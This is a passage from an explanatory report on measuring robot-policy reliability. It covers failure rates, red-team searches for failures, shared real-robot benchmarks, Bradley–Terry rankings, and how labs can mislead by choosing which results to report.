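Near misses are useful because they happen more often than serious harm. *HazardArena* (2026) gave a real robot unsafe instructions, such as putting a utensil into a power strip, after removing the physical danger. The researchers recorded whether the robot completed the hazardous action, carried out part of it, started towards it and stalled, or never began. The stalled attempts show a tendency towards unsafe actions that a count of completed hazards would miss. But to predict accidents from near misses, a lab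 needs to know how often a near miss leads to an accident, and that rate can change with the policy.

### Hours, operations and time between failures

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) published unusually detailed factory data in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*. Their robot inserted and soldered cables on an electric-motor production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes. Two of 324 operations failed because the software classified a cable as in place before it was.

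The failure rate was 0.6%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.1% to 2.2%. The average time between failures was 2 hours and 35 minutes, but because only two failures occurred, the data are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 43 minutes to 21 hours.

The robot worked without a fence. Even if it struck nobody in five hours of operation, the true rate could still be as high as about one blow every 1 hour and 43 minutes. The case for its safety around people therefore has to rest on its design. A monitoring system slows the robot when someone approaches and stops it if they come closer.

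The same failures can seem more or less frequent depending on the unit of exposure. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) tested a supermarket robot on 70 stocking tasks with about ten objects each. The robot handled more than 98% of the objects correctly but completed only 61 of the tasks (87%). Eight of the nine failures were partial, and one needed human intervention, a rate of one intervention per 70 tasks or per 724 objects. A shop planning its staff also needs to know how many hours the work took.

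Arkhangelskiy calculates the mean time between failures as

average time per attempt / share of attempts that fail

If attempts with the mug take 40 seconds on average and 5% fail, a failure occurs every 800 seconds on average. Slowing the robot to half speed would double the time between failures to 1,600 seconds, but the robot would still fail 50 times per 1,000 attempts. Labs should therefore report failures per attempt as well as per hour. Arkhangelskiy's calculation also counts attempts that run out of time, so it doesn't give the time between serious failures.

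Failures per mile or hour are also easier to compare than the distance or time between failures. Waymo's methodology page gives an example in which one driving system improves from 750,000 to 1,000,000 miles per crash and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the crash rate falls by 25% for the first and 50% for the second.

The failures and the hours or miles they are divided by must also come from the same operations. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. A robot company would make the same mistake if it divided the number of glasses broken at all its sites by the hours its robots worked at one site.

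### Looking for failures on purpose

A lab can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail at grasping, insertion or drawer opening. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits the robot's camera images, for example by adding a trash can, and predicts, without running the robot in the altered scene, which changes would harm performance.

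*ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests near the conditions where success turns into failure. For one robot arm, it recommends handling only objects lighter than 0.94 kg with a friction coefficient above 0.49. Half the attempts fail at that friction limit, so a factory would need a much wider margin.

Finding a failure can be worthwhile even if nobody knows how common it is. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) traced a large share of failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects. Engineers can fix that problem without estimating how often it causes failures.

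To estimate harm in use, however, a lab has to weight each situation's failure rate by how often the situation occurs. A deliberate search finds situations with high failure rates but does not show how common they are. *WAtcher* (2026) staged hazards for a real arm, such as a bottle in its path or a cup near the edge of a table. The hazard occurred in 43 of 60 trials without a guard program and in 6 of 60 with one. The guard also raised false alarms in 3 of 60 trials without a hazard.

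Suppose a robot performs 1,000 operations a day and meets one such hazard. At these rates, the guard would prevent about 0.6 hazardous outcomes a day and raise 50 false alarms. If the robot met 100 such hazards in the same 1,000 operations, the guard would prevent about 62 hazardous outcomes and raise 45 false alarms. The staged trials show that the guard works, but the owner needs field data on how often hazards occur to decide whether it is worth the interruptions.

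A lab can sometimes correct for deliberately difficult tests by weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in real use. Suppose it runs 100 trials with a glass beside the rack and 100 without, and something breaks in 30 of the first group and none of the second. The combined breakage rate is 15%. If a glass is there in only 1% of real operations, the corrected estimate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0%, or 0.3%. But 100 trials without a breakage are still consistent with a breakage rate of 3% in the ordinary scene. The lab still has to run many ordinary trials, because the overall rate could be ten times the corrected estimate.

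### When conditions change

Like the earlier lower bounds on success, a failure bound holds only for the conditions in which the trials were run. In *RoboPRO* (2026), adding clutter lowered the success rates of three policies by 9 to 13 percentage points. Their collision rates rose much more, from 9–15% in clean scenes to 32–45% in cluttered ones. A bound on collisions from the clean scenes would have been far too low for the cluttered ones, and the modest drop in success would have given little sign of the problem.

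More trials in the original scene cannot solve this problem. Let ε be the share of operations in the new setting that are unlike anything in the lab. If the policy might fail in all of them, then

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − ε) · *f*_lab + ε

With ε at 1%, a lab that has ruled out failure rates above 1% can guarantee only that the rate in the new setting is at most about 2%, or up to 20 failures a day at 1,000 operations a day. Even a million lab trials without a failure would only lower that limit to about ten a day. This worst case is pessimistic, but lowering it requires trials in the new setting or physical limits on what the robot can do.

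*Models Matter* (2026) gives an example of such limits from reinforcement learning on real hardware. Policies with unconstrained movements damaged or destroyed parts during training, and the worn parts changed the fit and friction in later trials. A controller that limited contact force regardless of the learned settings caused no comparable damage. Such a limit also works in unfamiliar scenes as long as the controller functions properly, although a gentle push can still knock a glass off a table.

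## Shared robots and standard protocols

Even when labs test their policies carefully, differences in tasks, robots and success criteria can make their success rates impossible to compare. In Abuelsamen's survey, no two papers stated the same success criterion. Shared benchmarks address this by testing many policies under common conditions, but they differ in which conditions they hold constant. RoboChallenge and *RoboDojo* run every policy on the same few robots and tasks. *RoboArena* lets evaluators invent the tasks and requires only that the two policies being compared face the same task. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, use both approaches side by side.

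| Benchmark | Same for every policy | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge | Robots, 30 tasks, starting scenes, demonstrations | How users train and run the policy |
| *RoboDojo* (real robots) | Robots, 18 tasks, starting scenes, lighting, demonstrations | Training method |
| *AutoEval* | Robots, five tasks, programs that reset and score | Policy and its training data |
| *RoboArena* | Type of robot, scene within each pair of trials | Task, place, evaluator's idea of "better" |
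| RoboColosseum, Open Track | Type of robot, scene and time limit within each pair | Task and place |
| RoboColosseum, Fine-tune Track | Tasks, 100 demonstrations per task, success rule | Training recipe |

### Early shared benchmarks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed task boards, panels of pegs, gears and connectors for a robot to assemble. Any lab can build one, but each lab supplies its own robot, cameras and lighting. FurnitureBench, a furniture-assembly benchmark, specifies the robot and workspace as well as the objects. Even then, results may not be comparable. *AutoEval* reports that labs struggle to reproduce a setup even with identical hardware, because policies are so sensitive to lighting and camera angle.

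The Real Robot Challenge and TOTO avoided the problem by keeping the robots in one place and letting researchers submit policies over the internet. RB2, from 2021, spread its tests over several labs and combined the labs' rankings instead of their raw scores, so the labs' setups didn't have to match. But researchers had to retrain every method for each lab and task, which kept the number of tasks small. Larger versions of this approach became practical once some policies could work in an unfamiliar room without retraining.

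### Fixed tasks on hosted robots

RoboChallenge offers ten robots of four types. Users run their policies on their own computers, which request camera images over the internet and send back movement commands. Operators don't have to install unfamiliar models and users don't have to reveal private ones, but the operators cannot check what is controlling the robot. A user could pass off 30 specialised policies as one general policy, or have a person steer the robot. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on users' honesty.

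Each policy attempts each of the 30 tasks ten times. In the first results, π0.5 succeeded in 43.7% of trials when trained separately for each task. (The official ranking gives 42.67%, a difference of three trials in 300.) It succeeded every time on three tasks and never on seven. When one copy per robot type learned all of that robot's tasks, with about 50 demonstrations per task, the success rate was about 18%. On tasks where the same image could appear at different stages, the five policies succeeded in only 5% of trials on average, because they acted on a single image at a time and could not tell which stage they had reached.

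RoboChallenge reuses the same starting scenes, so developers could tune a policy to them, although Yakefu and colleagues had not seen this happen. To guard against such tuning, *RoboDojo*'s evaluators use hidden scenes to check results from the public ones. Developers must also release the checkpoint and code to get a verified entry. Three people score each recording independently, without knowing which policy they are watching, and the benchmark publishes the recordings.

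Its 18 real tasks are hard for current policies. As of July 2026, π0.5 led the ten policies tested with 23 successes in 180 trials (12.8%), while people operating the same robots remotely succeeded every time. These operators each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the demonstrations, so they set a demanding standard, but their success shows that the hardware can do the tasks.

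InternVLA-A1 came second with 13 successes, 11 of them from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles. On the benchmark's 42 simulated tasks, it ranked eighth among these ten models. This is only weak evidence that simulation predicts real performance poorly, because the simulated tasks are deliberately different from the real ones and each real result came from a single training run per robot.

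### Automatic resets and scoring

*AutoEval* removes most of the human work from testing on a hosted robot. A policy trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations resets the scene after each trial, for example by closing the drawer. An image model trained on about 1,000 labelled pictures classifies the trial as a success or failure. The researchers use the reset policy and the image model only after each works correctly more than 95% of the time. If resets keep failing, the system messages a person.

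This is how one station ran the roughly 850 trials in 24 hours mentioned earlier. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work. However, the system works only for tasks that a robot can undo, and it records only success or failure.

Across tasks, the automatic success rates had an average correlation of 0.94 with those from human evaluation. The largest disagreement was over folding a cloth, where the system counted 12 successes in 50 trials for a policy called Open π0 and people counted 3. On the two tasks with a toy eggplant and a sink, the automatic and human results were identical in all 12 pairs. The paper describes separate trials run by people, but such an exact match would then be very unlikely, so people may have scored the same trials as the system. In that case, the match supports the automatic scoring but is little evidence about the automatic resets.

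On the task mentioned earlier, putting the eggplant in the sink, Open π0 succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones. On the reverse task, moving the eggplant from the sink to a basket, it succeeded in 45 of 50 simulated trials and 7 of 50 real ones. The simulated success rate was therefore far below the real one on the first task and far above it on the second.

Continuous testing can change the results. The researchers ran Open π0 on the drawer for about 11 hours, in nine batches of 50 trials. The success rate stayed within about ten percentage points for seven batches and then fell, which they attribute to overheating motors. The system now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours.

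### Blind comparisons across sites

*RoboArena* borrows its method from Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking people to choose between anonymous answers. Seven universities took part, all using the same type of robot arm on a movable table. A comparison works as follows:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random without revealing their names.
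2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as "put the mug on the rack".
3. Both policies attempt the task, one after the other, from closely matched starts.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

To turn these choices into a ranking, the Bradley–Terry model gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

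P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The odds that A beats B are therefore e^(θ_A − θ_B), and odds multiply along a chain of policies. Suppose evaluators prefer mug policy A to B in 15 of 20 comparisons (odds of 3 to 1), and B to C in 12 of 20 (1.5 to 1). Even if A and C are never compared directly, A's odds against C under the model are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, an 82% chance of winning.

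If A then wins only 14 of 20 against C, no set of abilities fits all three results exactly. The best fit gives A a 70% chance against B, B a 55% chance against C, and A a 75% chance against C. Benchmarks often convert abilities to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Here, A leads C by about 190 points.

The Bradley–Terry model ignores the task, although two policies that both fail at an impossible one reveal little about which is better. The *RoboArena* researchers therefore added task difficulty. Their model sorts comparisons into hidden groups and estimates how hard each group is, as well as how well each policy suits it. Leaving out that last part, the chance that A wins on a task of difficulty τ is

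P(A succeeds and B fails) = σ(θ_A − τ) · (1 − σ(θ_B − τ))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). If A succeeds 70% of the time on ordinary tasks and B 40%, exactly one of them succeeds in 54% of comparisons. On tasks that lower both policies' odds of success twentyfold, that happens in only 13%, so a hard task usually contributes little to the ranking.

#### The check against an exhaustive ranking

Evaluators in the study made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on the task in each comparison, for a total of 4,284 trials, and the researchers ranked all seven by average progress. The pairwise ranking matched this full ranking better than the ranking from a conventional test did, in which each policy ran 44 trials over 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

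However, the check favours the pairwise method, because the exhaustive ranking shares its scenes, tasks and evaluators and includes its 1,224 paired trials. The conventional test used other tasks. The result is good evidence that a sample of pairs can recover the ranking for one collection of scenes, but much weaker evidence that policies would rank the same way in scenes that other people chose.

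The main text also gives the ranks without confidence intervals, so readers can't tell which neighbouring policies differ reliably. If the 612 comparisons were spread evenly, each pair of policies would be compared about 29 times. For policies of similar ability, the Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap between any two would then have a margin of error of about 67 Elo points, even with results against other policies included. A policy that wins 60% of its comparisons with another is about 70 points ahead, so smaller leads could easily be due to chance.

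### RoboColosseum's two tracks

In their Open Track, Nguyen and colleagues compared five vision-language-action policies with three general language models, none of which had been trained for the particular task. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, full-time operators ran 5,699 blind comparisons on several types of robot at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories.

In 901 comparisons between a language model and a specialised policy, the language model made more progress in 394, the specialised policy made more in 265, and the other 242 were tied. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead of the specialised policies by 12 and 11 percentage points of progress, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5.

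Nguyen and colleagues rank the systems by success, modeling the chance that a system completes a task as σ(ability − difficulty). Each task appears in only one comparison, and two trials are too few to estimate its difficulty well, so the model also uses the evaluator's difficulty rating from 1 to 10. Systems succeeded in 30.7% of trials on tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. Evaluators seem to have given these ratings along with the results, and watching two robots fail can make a task look harder. If so, success falls as rated difficulty rises partly because failures raised the ratings, and the ranking may penalize some failures too little.

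#### Comparisons needed for a stable ranking

Nguyen and colleagues tested how many comparisons a stable ranking needs by repeatedly ranking the eight systems on random subsets of the data. With about 1,120 comparisons, an average of 90% of the 28 pairs of systems were in the same order as in the full ranking. Reaching 95% took about 4,760 comparisons.

These figures measure a subset's agreement with the full data, which include that subset, so agreement must reach 100% as the subset grows. At 4,760 comparisons, the subset is already 83% of the data. Splitting the sites into two separate halves is a better test. Rankings from the two halves agreed on about 85% of pairs for the Franka arm and the two-armed YAM robot. For the low-cost SO-101 arm, they agreed on 59%, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings.

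Choosing the comparisons carefully saves trials. If a pair of systems has met *n* times and its results have variance *V*, the server picks that pair with a probability proportional to

√(*V*/*n*) − √(*V*/(*n* + 1))

which is the amount by which one more meeting would reduce the standard error. With equal variances, a pair that has met 10 times is about 30 times as likely to come up as one that has met 100 times. This reached 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons, compared with about 1,000 when the server chose pairs evenly.

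#### Different rankings on different robots

In the Fine-tune Track, the five specialised policies learned 20 tasks, five for each of four robots, from the same 100 demonstrations per task. Each policy then had 25 trials per task. The table shows average progress, with the rank on each robot in brackets.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 humanoid | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85% (2) | 91% (1) | 97% (1) | 16% (4) | 8 |
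| GR00T N1.7 | 89% (1) | 56% (4) | 53% (4) | 23% (2) | 11 |
| MolmoAct2 | 72% (3) | 78% (2) | 72% (3) | 20% (3) | 11 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 55% (5) | 59% (3) | 48% (5) | 23% (1) | 14 |
| G0.5 | 59% (4) | 45% (5) | 89% (2) | 13% (5) | 16 |

Kendall's *W* measures how well such rankings agree. With *m* robots and *n* policies,

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *S* adds up the squared distances of the rank sums from their average, here 12. *S* is 38, so *W* = 456/1,920, or 0.24. Identical rankings would give 1. Nguyen and colleagues call 0.24 weak agreement, but random rankings give 1/*m* on average, which is 0.25 for four robots. These four rankings therefore agree no better than random ones would.

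Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, on which no policy completed any task. Without it, *W* rises to 0.51. Random rankings would average 0.33, and with only five policies the difference could be chance. Each robot also had its own tasks, so the changes in rank could be due to the tasks rather than the robots.

The two tracks also rank policies differently. On the three robots they share, only 13 of 30 pairs of specialised policies were in the same order in both tracks, fewer than the 15 expected by chance. On the Franka arm, π0.5 was last of the five in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second to last. The tracks use different tasks, starting checkpoints and scoring, so the reversals have several possible causes. Still, the Open Track ranking would have been little help to someone choosing a policy to train on their own task.

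### Why a rank is not a success rate

LingBot-VLA v2 ranks first on the humanoid even though it had no successes in 125 trials. In the Open Track, MolmoAct2 had the highest estimate among the specialised policies in all six task categories. Its expected scores against an average opponent were 58% to 77%, but its success rates were only 6% to 13%.

This can happen because a ranking model uses only the differences between policies' abilities. Adding the same amount to every policy's ability leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, so we can't tell from comparisons alone whether the policies are all good or all bad. RoboColosseum's model does include success, but the success rate still depends on the tasks. A lead of about 380 Elo points could mean success rates of 90% and 50% on easy tasks, or 10% and 1.2% on hard ones.

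Evaluators' preferences can also reflect more than task success. In *RoboArena*, evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more quickly or confidently. This is useful to know, but it makes the ranking harder to interpret as a measure of how often a robot completes its task.

Two benchmarks may rank policies in a similar order even when the success rates differ. NVIDIA reports that policy rankings on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with those in *RoboArena*. On one set of RoboLab tasks, π0-FAST succeeded in 98 of 420 trials (23%) and π0 in 27 (6%). The correlation gives some reason to expect π0-FAST to do better than π0 on a real robot, but not to expect the same success rates.

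### Performance in late 2026

The best policies' success rates differ from one shared benchmark to another. The following results are all for π0.5 on real robots, after training on demonstrations of the test tasks.

| Benchmark and robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RoboColosseum, G1 humanoid | 0% |
| *RoboDojo*, Piper X | 3% |
| *RoboDojo*, ARX X5 | 13% |
| *RoboDojo*, Piper | 22% |
| RoboChallenge, four types of robot | 44% |
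| RoboColosseum, SO-101 | 78% |
| RoboColosseum, Franka | 84% |
| RoboColosseum, YAM | 94% |

A developer could truthfully describe π0.5 as almost reliable or almost useless, depending on which row of the results table they cited. The high success rates come from a few tasks it was trained on, such as opening a microwave, at the site where operators had recorded the demonstrations. When not trained for the task, no system in the Open Track succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category.

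General language models have since overtaken specialised policies in the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) reports that language models hold the top two places. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 2,051 points, about 800 more than π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024. Nine of the top ten policies came out within the previous three months.

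The index also follows five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025. Over those three months, the share of their tasks on which the best policy succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. On the real robots of the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, however, the top language model fully completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees.

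Simulated tests show similarly uneven abilities. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials with a simulated humanoid. It succeeded in every trial that involved playing a toy piano or using an abacus, but no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

RoboColiseum, spelled with an "i", is a separate simulation platform with 78 tasks and no connection to the 5,699 real comparisons. In its October results, as reported by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心 in *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), two specialised policies narrowly led Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra overall. The gap was much wider on general manipulation, where the specialised policies listed in the report scored 63 to 66 points and the language models scored 39 to 47.

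#### What a pooled index can show

Pooling lets the index compare policies that never ran on the same benchmark by using other policies that share benchmarks with them, just as the Bradley–Terry model compared mug policies A and C. The index also depends less on the quirks of one set of tasks. A rise in the index as large as that of the latest language models is therefore good evidence of real progress in robot control.

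Its units are easy to misread as a ratio of success rates. A lead of 800 points gives GPT-6.2 Astra odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark, but doesn't mean it succeeds 100 times as often. A policy that scored 11% on every benchmark would always outscore one that scored 10%, though a buyer would hardly notice the difference.

Giving each policy a single rating also assumes that policies rank in roughly the same order everywhere, and RoboColosseum's results give reason to doubt that. If the order changes with the robot, a policy's place in a pooled index depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes and which of them tested that policy. Playground, for instance, rates GPT-6.2 Sol from one robot benchmark.

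Playground estimates that, if the pace since September continues for a year, the top system will complete about nine in ten of those hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The range between the two projections is a better guide than either figure. The faster projection rests on less than three months of data, in which two models released eight days apart added 281 points.

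### Standardisation against diversity

When tasks are fixed, other people can repeat the results and trace the failures. If a policy never inserts the charger in ten trials from known starting conditions, its developers know what to work on and can run the same test after changing it. *RoboArena* acknowledges that its evaluations make it hard to study one factor at a time, because every comparison may have a new room, task and camera position.

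The advantage of diversity is clearest for claims about tasks in general. The variance formula for the IKEA shelves applies here too, with tasks in place of scenes. π0.5's true success rates appear to vary across the 18 *RoboDojo* tasks with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If those tasks were a random sample from a larger set, their average success rate, with ten trials per task, would have a standard error of about 4 points. Trying 180 different tasks once each would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points. With ten trials per task, a lab would need about 46 tasks, or 460 trials, for the same precision. But a single trial per task gives almost no information about which tasks the policy can do.

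No benchmark here draws its tasks at random from a defined population, though. *RoboArena* lets evaluators choose tasks that seem worth trying, and presents it as an advantage that these choices will adapt as policies improve. This keeps the comparisons informative, but an average success rate that stays at 40% from one year to the next could hide a great deal of progress, because evaluators may have moved on to harder tasks.

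A developer tracking one policy over time needs fixed tasks, preferably with some hidden starting conditions, while someone choosing a general policy for unfamiliar rooms learns more from varied tasks. A benchmark can offer both, as RoboColosseum does, but its tracks disagree, which is a good reason to keep their results separate instead of averaging them.

### Who runs and pays for the benchmarks

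Many of the people who run these benchmarks also build policies. Three of the *RoboArena* researchers helped write the paper behind π0-FAST-DROID, the strongest policy in their test. Several members of Nguyen and colleagues' team helped develop MolmoAct2, and that project supplied the training data for two of the Open Track's robots. In that track, MolmoAct2 did best among the specialised policies in every task category. Evaluators did not know which policy was running, but the result may still reflect familiarity with the data and hardware as well as a better policy. In the Fine-tune Track, where everyone had the same new demonstrations, MolmoAct2 did not lead on any robot.

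Blind testing limits favouritism during trials, but the organisers still choose the robots, tasks, training data and ranking formula. *RoboDojo* tries to limit commercial influence on those choices. A non-profit foundation maintains its leaderboard, academic institutions are to govern it jointly, and companies may not fund or operate the official tests.

Companies are involved in other benchmarks. The robotics company Dexmal and the AI company Hugging Face wrote the RoboChallenge paper, and their staff trained its two highest-scoring entries. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Positronic Robotics launched PhAIL to measure robots as commercial users would, by units per hour and time between failures. Its partners supply computing and data. Playground invites developers to have their models evaluated, so the companies it ranks may also be its customers. None of this shows that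 the results are biased, but published trial videos and counts matter more when outsiders can't repeat the test.

Someone also has to keep paying for operators and repairs after the first paper. The blog itcanthink points out in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that keep changing. *RoboArena* asks users to contribute labour, and evaluators earn one comparison for their own policy for each comparison they run. This spreads the work, but it means competitors help score each other's policies, and the researchers have not tested how well the system resists deliberately false ratings. RoboColosseum instead employs up to 30 full-time operators, with a grant from Singapore's National Robotics Programme, and has promised academic partners 10,000 free hours of evaluation. Paid operators have less reason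 to favour a policy, but the tests then depend on continued funding.

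## Reading a published success rate

When a lab tests its own policy, readers see only the trials and details that the lab publishes. They can check the arithmetic and sometimes work out a missing number, but they cannot recover the results of unreported trials.

### Two audits of published papers

Abuelsamen's survey of multi-fingered hands draws on a collection of 219 works, including 113 papers that train or evaluate a policy in their own experiments. The survey found a trial count in 70 of those 113. Abuelsamen worked alone and may have missed counts that some papers state, so at most 43 papers omit one. The survey covers two-fingered grippers only as a comparison, so its percentages may not hold for the many policies that use them.

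Even when a paper states its success rule, its success rate can be hard to interpret. Abuelsamen gives the example of *Visual Dexterity*, which measures how far an object is from its target orientation when the controller predicts that the object has reached the goal and stops. The policy therefore determines when its own trial ends. Another paper could use the same orientation tolerance with a different stopping rule, and the two success rates would not be comparable.

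For *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on vision-language-action policies. They typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. Arkhangelskiy calls these "standard-practice" papers and names the Toyota study by Barreiros and colleagues as the one recent exception. The sample is small, and it comes from someone proposing a better method. Even if the 13 papers were a random sample, up to 21% of all such papers could plausibly report confidence intervals.

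Omitting the confidence interval is less serious than omitting the number of trials. Readers can calculate the 95% Wilson interval (58–92%) from 16 successes in 20 trials, but not from "80%" alone. A paired test of two policies requires each policy's result from each starting condition, which the totals don't contain.

### Choosing what to report

A lab can publish only accurate numbers and still mislead readers if it chooses which ones to report after seeing the results. Nobody knows how often this happens, because papers don't show the trials they leave out. Researchers can more easily find out how much each choice about what to report could change a success rate.

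Suppose a lab has five checkpoints of the mug policy, each with a true success rate of 60%, and tests each one ten times. A single checkpoint has a 16.7% chance of succeeding at least eight times. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

1 − (1 − 0.167)⁵ ≈ 60%

The best of the five scores averages 77%, so reporting only that score overstates the success rate by an average of 17 percentage points. With 50 trials per checkpoint, the average overstatement would be about 8 points. As with the ten variants of the mug policy described earlier, a lab can avoid this bias by running new trials of the chosen checkpoint and reporting only those.

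Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Tuning Strategies for Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, measured a similar effect in simulation. They trained the open policy Octo ten times on the same 20 demonstrations per task and tested each version 25 times on each of ten tasks. The average success rate was 31.2%. Averaging only the lowest result for each task gave 18.8%, and averaging only the highest gave 49.2%.

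Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to unstable training, but much of it could come from the small tests. Even if all ten versions were equally good and every trial were independent, picking the best result for each task would raise the average to about 45%. Either way, a lab that reported only the best results would make the method look much better than it is. These figures are not evidence that any lab has selected its real-robot results this way.

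#### Tasks and baselines

The same paper shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a comparison. With 100 demonstrations per task, the tuned version of Octo and another method, ACT, were practically tied at 64.6% and 64.5%. Octo did better on seven tasks and ACT on three, including turning a tap, where ACT succeeded 97% of the time and Octo 28%. Without those three tasks, Octo would have led by 73% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues reported all ten tasks, but if they had reported only the seven on which Octo did better, readers could not have known that the methods were practically tied across all ten.

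A new method can also look good because the lab put less work into the baseline, the older method used for comparison. In the same simulated tests, Octo succeeded in 28.7% of trials when it output movements of the gripper, as in its original design, and in 64.5% when it output changes in joint angles. If a lab used joint angles for its own method and left the baseline unchanged, it could report a gain of about 36 percentage points even if its new idea contributed nothing.

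Checking whether a baseline's results make sense can reveal possible reporting errors. Zhang and colleagues report that the success rate of one baseline, Diffusion Policy, fell from 36.0% with 50 demonstrations to 22.5% with 100. More data should not normally make a method that much worse. The ten task scores behind the 22.5% are also within 0.4 points of those in another table for a different system, a version of Octo with a diffusion component. One set of numbers may have ended up in the wrong table, so that comparison is best ignored.

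#### Averages

An average over tasks, like an average over mixed scenes, can hide a task on which the policy usually fails. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on a test of robot programs that the model had written beforehand. The robot ran eight tasks 30 times each and succeeded in 92.1% of trials, with a Wilson interval of 88–95%. The 19 failures could be spread evenly, at two or three per task, or they could all come from one task, which would then have a success rate of 37% while the other seven had 100%. A buyer who needs only one of the eight tasks should look for the success count for that task.

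The same applies to Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF that runs each of 16 tasks 30 times on a two-armed robot. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. If both models completed all 480 trials, the 95% interval for the gain is about 16 to 27 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. But readers can infer little about any one task from the average. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, models had failed to unfold a T-shirt in all 143 valid trials.

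#### Excluded trials and chosen videos

The word "valid" implies that some trials may not have counted. 量子位 reports that XDOF filters out hardware deviations and random disturbances. That can be reasonable, since a failure caused by a broken cable isn't evidence about the policy. But people may look harder for a hardware fault after a failure than after a success, which would inflate the success rate.

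Some papers report excluding real-robot trials from their success rates. As described earlier, *AutoEval* repeated trials in which the motors failed, and *Emergent Dexterity* left out attempts that dislodged the fixtures. Papers may also exclude trials without saying so, but these two cases are not evidence of that.

If a lab reports how many trials it excluded, readers can calculate how much the exclusions could change the success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 27 of 30 trials and the lab excludes five others. The reported rate is 90%. It would be 77% if all five counted as failures and 91% if all five counted as successes.

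Videos are even easier to select. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good video in ten attempts. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a company announcement, introduces some of its videos as "evaluation highlights", so readers know they were selected. It also includes recordings of robots working for hours without interruption, which are much better evidence of reliability because nobody can cut a failure out of the middle.

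### The results of π∗0.6, line by line

A careful reader can learn a lot from the results in the paper behind that announcement, *π∗0.6*, which describes a vision-language-action policy that improves with practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained the policy on demonstrations, then let it attempt a task on real robots and labelled each attempt as a success or failure. For some tasks, an expert also took over by remote control to correct mistakes. The researchers then trained the policy on all of this data and, for some tasks, repeated the process.

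The paper gives a success rule and a time limit for every task:

| Task | Success rule | Success rate in the text |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked in the right corner of the table within 200 s | Over 90% |
| Varied laundry | Button-up shirt folded correctly and stacked within 500 s | Below the "90%+ range" |
| Double espresso | All steps completed within 200 s, with no critical mistake such as a spill | "90%+ range" |
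| Cardboard boxes | Flat sheet turned into an assembled, stacked box within 600 s | "90%+ range" |
| One orange T-shirt | Folded with the collar centred and facing up within 200 s | 97% |

This is more than many papers provide, but the time limits seem inconsistent with the paper's statement that the tasks take 5 to 15 minutes.

#### How many trials

The bar charts show success rates with standard errors but not the number of trials. According to an appendix, the team collected 300 episodes on four robot stations to report performance for T-shirts and shorts. If the final policy succeeded in 270 of 300 trials, its Wilson interval would be 86–93%. But it is unclear from the appendix whether each policy had 300 trials. If five policies shared the trials equally, each would have 60, and the interval for a 90% success rate would be 80–95%.

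The appendix also lists 450 evaluation episodes for varied laundry and 414 autonomous episodes for espresso. It describes them as data collected to improve the policy, so they may not be the trials behind the final success rates.

Error bars can help to fill this gap. If the lab used the usual formula for the standard error *s*, a reader can measure *s* on the chart and solve for the number of trials:

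*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) / *s*²

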